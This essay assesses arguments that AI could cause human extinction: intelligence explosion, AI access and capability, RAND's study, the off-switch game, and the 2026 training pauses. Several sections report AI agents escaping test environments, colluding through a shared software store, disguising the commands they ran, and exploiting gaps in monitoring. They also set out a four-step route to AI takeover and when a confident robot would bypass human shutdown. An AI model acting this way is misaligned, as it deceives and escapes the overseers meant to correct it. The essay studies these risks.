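Some supporters expect AI progress to speed up rather than level off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

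Chalmers set out this argument as numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

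Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also applies only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to continue, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily refine the method to get geniuses. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve a program or a learning process that already works.

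The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on, as in one of Chalmers's own examples, the total gain never reaches 22%, however many generations follow. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so seeing an AI design a more intelligent successor once wouldn't show which sequence had begun.

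The process could also speed up. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but sees no reason to think the physical limits are anywhere near human ability.

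### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis very thin. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a fairly small difference in design ability led to the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one moment in the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer.

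Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies put vastly more money and labour into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI systems wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that are left to find.

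Bottlenecks are another problem. If an AI could do nine-tenths of a 100-hour job instantly, the job would still take 10 hours. Building chip factories and power stations takes time too, and growth may run into physical limits on energy and transistor size.

Thorstad's remaining objection is less convincing. He points out that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers notes that his own argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. The second link depends on whether the AI wins, and linear gains in rating may be enough for that.

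Together, Thorstad's objections make a strong case against confidence in an intelligence explosion. They weaken the second link much less, because it doesn't require one. Carlsmith's argument, for example, doesn't require superintelligence, and the systems it does require could develop slowly. Thorstad accepts that such arguments avoid his main criticism, but says they have more to prove elsewhere. He argues that if AI improves gradually, rival systems will exist and people will have time to react. A system with good but not magical abilities would also need a specific way to destroy humanity, and he doubts that anyone has described one in enough detail.

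### How strong the feedback is now

When Good and Chalmers wrote, nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues have now made a rough attempt. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

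Their reasoning follows a small improvement once round the loop:

1. Somebody finds a way to train AI with 1% less waste.
2. The resulting models gain about 0.065 of a point in capability.
3. Each extra point has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, so this gain raises it by about 0.6%.
4. That extra research yields a further improvement of about 0.6%.

The 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of 0.6%, which leads to a still smaller one, so the effect dies away. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, the further improvement would have to be at least 1%, which would require each point of capability to raise research productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

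The 9% figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Capability rose by 16 points between February 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit was close to nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But the 9% is an average, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

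The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's use of computing power for AI coding has grown a great deal. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

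People also can't settle whether an AI could become capable enough by watching how fast AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how strongly AI improvements lead to further improvements, using a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above one, improvements compound. Progress can be fast while the number is below one if companies keep adding people and chips, and the number can rise above one before any acceleration is visible.

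Some direct evidence suggests that AI finds the easy improvements and then struggles. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving a program to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. In a similar practical test, METR gave six AI models a training program that people had already improved dozens of times, with up to $10,000 to spend on making it faster. The Decoder reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the task. This supports Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, although one heavily optimised program is a hard test.

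Even a self-sustaining loop might not establish the second link. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI programs, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An AI could become superb at the first and improve only slowly at the second, which is a modern form of Chalmers's worry about correlated abilities. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a better way of learning and so suddenly become broad. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might be harder to control, which concerns the fourth link.

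### "It is too far away"

Of the 111 AI experts who answered the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it. Even if existing methods cannot produce AGI, new ones could, and the second link does not require AGI by any particular date.

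Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have been wrong in both directions. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion by 2021. Lately, forecasters have more often expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert surveyed substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to distrust long timelines based on what AI couldn't do a year or two ago, but it doesn't show that short timelines are right, since benchmark scores may improve much faster than the abilities they are meant to measure.

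Current forecasts of when general AI will arrive still differ widely. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

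Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. Someone who considers that too far away to worry about is making a judgement about priorities, and would still have to give the second link a substantial probability. AI could also become capable enough to satisfy that link before or after AGI arrives. A system could surpass everyone at hacking and persuasion while remaining mediocre at accounting, and so satisfy the link before anybody called it AGI. Or it could outperform nine in ten professionals in every office job and still be no match for the best people working together.

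## Whether a capable AI would have the means to cause extinction

The third step in the argument is opportunity. An AI might be able to plan a deadly act but lack the access, resources or time to carry it out. Similarly, a burglar who knows how to open a bank vault cannot rob it if he is in prison, has no drill, or needs six hours but the guard returns in one.

Capability and opportunity are separate questions, although they affect each other. A good enough hacker, for example, doesn't need anyone to give him a password. Some versions of the argument combine the two questions. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen examines one with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A reader might accept the first premise because she expects very clever systems, without noticing that "powerful" could also mean having factories and weapons.

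Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) tells a general audience that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. People who use AI as a weapon supply the access themselves. The four-link argument is about AI systems acting on their own goals, so its proponents have to explain how those systems would get access.

### Disaster, loss of power and extinction

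Many people readily accept that AI could cause a disaster but doubt that it could kill everyone. This distinction is reasonable because the two outcomes require different means.

| Outcome | What an AI would need |
|---|---|
| A disaster that kills many people | Access to something dangerous, perhaps only once |
| Permanent loss of human power | Lasting control over things such as armies, the economy and the development of new AI |
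| Extinction | A way to reach everybody, including people who hide or live far away, and to keep operating after society collapses |

Supporters sometimes treat disempowerment and extinction as a single event. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* says humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct", quickly or gradually, and thinks this could be more likely than not.

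### "It has no body" and "it needs us"

Whether an AI would have the means to cause extinction depends on whether people or machines would carry out its instructions. The simplest objection is that an AI has no body, but generals and dictators are dangerous because other people carry out their orders.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues developed a stronger objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment, and that AI currently does none of these to people. Instead, people provide AI's electricity, chips and networks. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

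This objection starts from the supporters' own claim that an AI would have a reason to stay in operation. If so, it would also have a reason to keep the staff of its power stations alive. But it would need only some people, and they wouldn't have to be free, just as farmers depend on their cattle without giving them a say in how the farm is run. An AI's dependence on people is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a loss of human power.

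An AI's dependence on people also protects them only while it lasts. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and power stations, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were no longer needed. They think this is a long way off because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. But an AI that could achieve its goal before the electricity failed would have little reason to protect the people who supply it. Some AIs also don't protect themselves. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, some agents gave up their own attempts.

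Supporters also reply that an AI could pay or persuade people to do what it can't do itself. Richards and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the manipulation would fail, since fraudulent emails still work despite years of staff training.

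### What OpenAI's agents reached

Another common reply is that people will give AI systems access because access makes them useful. For example, an assistant needs to open the accounts to do the bookkeeping. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can also gain access that nobody meant to give them.

On 21 July, when OpenAI first acknowledged its part in the attack, it said a single agent had escaped from a test and reached the internet. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated", according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

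About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately, but the agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. These attempts seemed to be small tests, though Cotra adds that more extensive ones might have been harder to detect.

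The incident is strong evidence that an AI can reach more than what people knowingly connect it to, but much weaker evidence that it could reach a weapon or a laboratory. The agents targeted a technology company and used computing power that OpenAI supplied. Military networks may be better protected, and many physical processes still need a person present.

Experts also disagreed about how new the attack was. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that such breaches were possible with technology available well outside the leading laboratories, and that his company's agents had achieved similar results. If he is right, the incident is a less impressive sign of what the most advanced models can do, but more systems could carry out such an attack. Defenders can also use AI. Geo News reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model to help contain the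 attack.

### A route, or an assumption that one exists

Cotra thinks an incident like this could eventually lead to an AI takeover, and she describes how:

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's security and monitoring.
3. The company hands over more and more work, until the agents control the company and the development of later systems.
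4. By then, governments and armed forces may fully depend on those systems, and the agents can seize power by force.

She expects the leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, and thinks the rest could plausibly follow.

Each step in this route explains who would provide the access and why. A reader can dispute the third step, for instance, by arguing that companies will keep people in charge of important decisions. The first step extends behaviour that investigators have already seen, whereas the last depends on a forecast of how governments will use AI. When a reader of Cotra's post asked how the takeover would happen, another replied that only the first step was supposed to happen within six months. The reader who had asked concluded that the force would probably be nuclear. Cotra's route ends with the agents in power, so it needs a further step to reach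 extinction.

Other replies don't describe a route to extinction. In the last step of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out, for example, a superintelligence simply outwits people. Supporters often defend this kind of claim by comparing it to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves he will play.

A beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves, if both start with all their pieces. But a grandmaster who has only a king can't checkmate anyone. Similarly, someone who argues that AI could cause extinction doesn't have to predict its exact moves, but does have to show that it would start with enough access, money or help for its skill to matter. A critic's failure to think of a way AI could cause extinction doesn't settle the question either, since a beginner would also fail to think of most of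 the grandmaster's winning moves.

| Reply | Support it has now | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| People will grant access because it is useful | Companies already build agents to do long tasks on their own | The access will extend to things that could kill on a vast scale |
| An AI can take access | The attack on Hugging Face | Better-protected systems are also within reach |
| An AI can pay or persuade people | Human criminals do both | Enough people will help, and nobody will expose the plan |
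| Automation will end the dependence on people | Machines already do some of the work | Machines will be able to run and repair the whole supply chain |

### Untrained people in a laboratory

If an AI needs people to act for it, one question is how much it could help them do work they have never done before. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use the internet but no AI, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

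Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped somewhat. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they combined the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a reduced chance of success, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely.

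The trial was also too small given how rare success was. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

These results give some support to the objection that AI lacks a body. The models did well on written biology tests, but their advice was a poor substitute for hands-on laboratory experience. The work would have been even harder if the participants had needed to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

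But an AI with money could try to hire trained people. The trial didn't test that, or whether a model could direct people towards its own goal, because the participants decided when to ask for help. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

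In 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, without considering how likely it was to try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

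They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, which is a demanding standard. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster that spared only one person in a million would leave about 8,000, although survivors scattered around the world might never find one another.

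The team examined three scenarios. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions in their report:

| Scenario | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out |
| Deliberate, extreme heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it |

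Vermeer's article states the second conclusion a little more strongly, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, so an AI would have to find another way to reach them.

The team also identified four things that an AI would need in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
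- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

According to the team, an AI that lacked even one of these would fail. Today's systems clearly lack the last, because they would stop working soon after the people who maintain them died. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He concludes that causing extinction would be very hard, but that it isn't absurd to say AI could do it.

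Critics can quote the first half of that conclusion and supporters the second, but neither half is a probability. The difficulty depends on who makes the attempt, and a system far more capable than the RAND researchers might find a method they missed, though anyone who relies on this possibility is again assuming that such a method exists. The study also covers only three dangers, and it mentions that an adversary might combine several methods. It is good evidence that killing everyone would take much more than one spectacular attack. Forecasters who disagree about the risk differ partly over how much more it would take.

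### From takeover to extinction

The RAND scenarios mostly concern an AI that attacks while people still run the world. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on dangers to humanity's survival, objects that a takeover could come first. It argues that once people have permanently lost control, an AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans. It adds that past genocides show how easily whoever controls a population can kill it, even with simple technology.

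Causing extinction would be easier for an AI that was already in control. It wouldn't have to hide its actions from governments, and it could build machines to replace its human maintainers before it harmed them. It could also wait if survivors isolated themselves for years.

An AI might also cause extinction without intending to. The RAND researchers say that nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally, partly because it would require hiding the work from human observers. After an AI takeover, there might be no observers with the power to object. Richards and colleagues say that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably changed the atmosphere and helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. They use this example to argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, but it also shows that a species can cause a mass extinction without preying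 on others or intending them harm. An AI's industry might have a similar effect if nothing limited its growth.

But losing control doesn't make every method more effective. It wouldn't increase the number of warheads in the world, for example, and every past genocide left at least the killers alive. The Observatory's reply also doesn't explain why an AI in power would want everyone dead, or would care so little about people that it let them die. The AI might need the land and energy people use, or see them as a possible threat, but leaving them alone might also take almost none of its resources.

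Suppose a reader imagines an AI with dangerous goals and superior capability. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it takes power permanently and, if it does, a 25% chance that everyone eventually dies as a result. If it doesn't take power, she thinks there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone anyway.

P(extinction) = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 5.8%

If the RAND study persuades her to cut the 1% to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 5.1%. If she instead decides that an AI in power would probably leave people alone, and cuts the 25% to 5%, it falls to 1.8%. The RAND study could matter more with other starting numbers, but a reader who thinks takeover is the main danger should focus mostly on how likely a takeover is and what would happen to people afterwards.

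## Whether people could keep or regain control

The fourth link in the argument is that people will fail to prevent or correct what a dangerous AI does. Two common replies are that people would just turn it off and that they wouldn't build it in the first place. The idea of turning it off is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But Turing said the danger could still give people anxiety.

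Both replies are forecasts about what people will do, so they need evidence about people as well as about machines.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a brief case that people could keep control of AI. He said that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the simple way to deal with it is "don't build one."

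Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested at a conference in Stockholm in 2016 that people would notice if computers were trying to destroy them and would start turning the machines off, according to Gizmodo Australia. He imagined the AI moving itself from one machine to another in a "mad race to the last computer", and dismissed this as the plot of a film.

Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with the point that AI depends on people for its supplies, and reconstruct the argument like this:

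1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include decisions about whether to:
   - build it;
   - give up control of the resources it needs;
   - automate the whole economy;
   - give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
   - shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

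Therefore, people are able to prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The conclusion that people *can* stop a dangerous AI is compatible with the fourth link, which is that they *will* fail to stop it. Someone can oversleep and miss a train they were able to catch. The argument counts against the link only with the added premise that people will use at least one of their opportunities.

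Many supporters of the four-link argument would accept the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause was an attempt to use a checkpoint.

Schmidt's own view has changed. In 2016 he took it for granted that people would be able to turn the computers off. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, although he was thinking mainly of people misusing it. In December 2024 he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and Fortune (2024) reports that he also wanted people to make sure the AI couldn't counteract the attempt. A few months later, according to Fortune (2025), he co-wrote a strategy for superintelligence based on deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. His change of mind is weak evidence about AI, but it draws attention to the assumption that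 most needs defending, which is that people will be able to turn AI off.

### Once a superintelligence exists

Of the checkpoints in the list, only the decision to build a superintelligence comes before it exists. Swoboda and colleagues think the later ones offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets instead of waiting for people to supply resources. It could manipulate public opinion, impersonate people, and hack into military networks that nobody had given it access to. It might become so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would badly disrupt society. It would also expect shutdown attempts and could store copies of itself in many places beforehand. This last possibility resembles the race that Schmidt found absurd.

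Much of this reply rests on the definition of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's, and they count planning and manipulation among the domains in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people. If a system is by definition far better than people at anticipating and countering plans, we should expect people's plans to stop it to fail. But the definition is no evidence that anyone will build such a system, so a reader who was unsure about the capability link should be just as unsure after reading the reply.

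The definition also doesn't cover the system's situation. To store copies of itself, a superintelligence would need other computers that could run it and enough time before anyone noticed. It might get both, depending on how its developers house and monitor it.

The reply also applies less well to systems that are dangerous without being superintelligent. One of the systems in Carlsmith's argument, for example, could be very good at hacking but bad at predicting how a government will react. "We would just turn it off" is a much better answer for such a system. People might also learn from each shutdown how to manage the next one, unless an early success made them careless.

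### The off-switch game

In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or monitor them, so designers can't assume that a machine will leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason to leave it alone. They studied a simple game between a person and a robot, in which the robot has a plan and chooses one of three actions:

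- carry out the plan at once, without letting the person stop it;
- tell the person the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the plan being worth +10.

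Expected value if it acts at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Expected value if it waits = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working even though it thinks the plan is probably good. If lightning were likely to cut the robot's power, the robot would have no similar reason to allow that, because lightning would stop good plans as often as bad ones.

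A robot that is certain its plan is good gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does worse by waiting:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits for a person who is never wrong | Waits for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% confident should therefore bypass someone who is wrong 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but the trade-off is basically the same. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

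The same reasoning is less comforting when the passenger is an adult and the machine is wrong. The calculation doesn't require the robot's confidence to be justified, so a robot that is mistakenly certain will bypass the person just when it most needs correction. Designers could make robots less confident, but a robot that is unsure about everything isn't much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this "a fine balance". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to the robot, which is a problem for anyone who wants a general-purpose assistant.

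The result also assumes that the person understands the plan well enough to judge it, that the robot does what it said it would, and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot has another source, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. The game covers only one decision, whereas a real system would make many.

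The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. A chess program whose only goal is to win has no reason to let someone switch it off, even if it is unsure which move is best, because that person isn't trying to help it win. For the same reason, the game doesn't apply to the systems in the first link. It describes a kind of machine that people could safely control, but not how to train one.

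### "Don't build one"

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision about whether to build a superintelligence is the more promising point to intervene, because people don't yet have to outwit it. But they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time, or cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Their doubts suggest four conditions that must hold for an opportunity to lead to an intervention.

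*Someone has to notice the danger.* This can be hard because new abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and developers still understand little about how their models work. Methods for looking inside a model sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations.

*The people involved have to agree.* They may disagree about the evidence, or about whether people should stay in charge at all. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an Axios colleague's reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Noticing a problem won't be enough if some of the people best placed to shut a system down don't think anyone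 should.

*Someone needs the authority to stop the work.* A company can stop its own project but not a rival's, and a government's laws mostly apply only within its borders.

*A company that stops alone loses its place in the race while its competitors continue.* Suppose five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, for a total of 10%. Each company values avoiding the disaster at 100 and its place in the race at 5. A company that stops alone gains 2 from the lower risk but loses 5, so it carries on. If all five stopped, each would gain 10 and lose 5, so all would be better off, but none has a reason to stop first. "Don't build one" is good advice for the five together, but no single company can follow it for the others.

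The example leaves out how one company can influence another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says job candidates often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that its rivals become much more interested in the practice when they hear this. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies in the other direction. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and losing a few engineers is a much smaller incentive than losing a market.

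People need only one checkpoint to work, which helps the critic's case, but all four conditions have to hold at that checkpoint. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, a checkpoint would work about 24% of the time. With five independent checkpoints, people would have about a 75% chance of stopping the AI at least once. But if the checkpoints all worked or all failed together, for instance because nobody ever had the authority to act, the chance would still be about 24%.

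### The pauses of 2026

No leading AI company joined the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues argued that if companies couldn't agree to stop while profits were still limited, there was no good reason to expect them to act responsibly when the stakes were highest. In 2026, with much more money involved, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work.

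| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller-scale training continued, and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| Anthropic, summer | Some AI training, after its models took unauthorised actions | Most of the work had resumed by 1 September |
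| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, for its next model | The company moved it to January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the pause may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security measures brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

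Anthropic was more confident at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its own work. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an outside test environment had mistakenly allowed internet access.

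In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security in the summer, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it fixed these flaws and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

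Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither had verified the fixes.

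A critic of the four-link argument can fairly say that these companies eventually noticed something wrong and stopped, even though no law required it and they lost something by stopping. Swoboda and colleagues treated the companies' refusal to pause in 2023 as evidence of how they would behave later, so the companies' willingness to pause in 2026 should count as evidence too.

But the companies were slow to notice. OpenAI's earlier monitoring didn't cover all the runs in which models used tools, and since July the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It presumably didn't know about most of these incidents when they happened, or it would have told the organisations sooner. The pauses were also short and partial, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

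It is also unclear how much the pauses show about whether people could stop a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing training runs on their own computers, and none of these accounts describes a model that tried to prevent the pause.

The companies have since made stopping depend less on people deciding to stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the pause would be automatic if nobody resolved the alert in time, and that Anthropic had built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human. Under rules like these, suspicious activity stops unless people agree to let it continue, which helps when they disagree, but only if the monitor detects the problem.

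### A delay without an incident

Anthropic announced its November delay on the 30th. Amodei said it was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model in research to make later models more capable.

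Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents for its stock-market listing, and it kept releasing products. The post concedes that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence.

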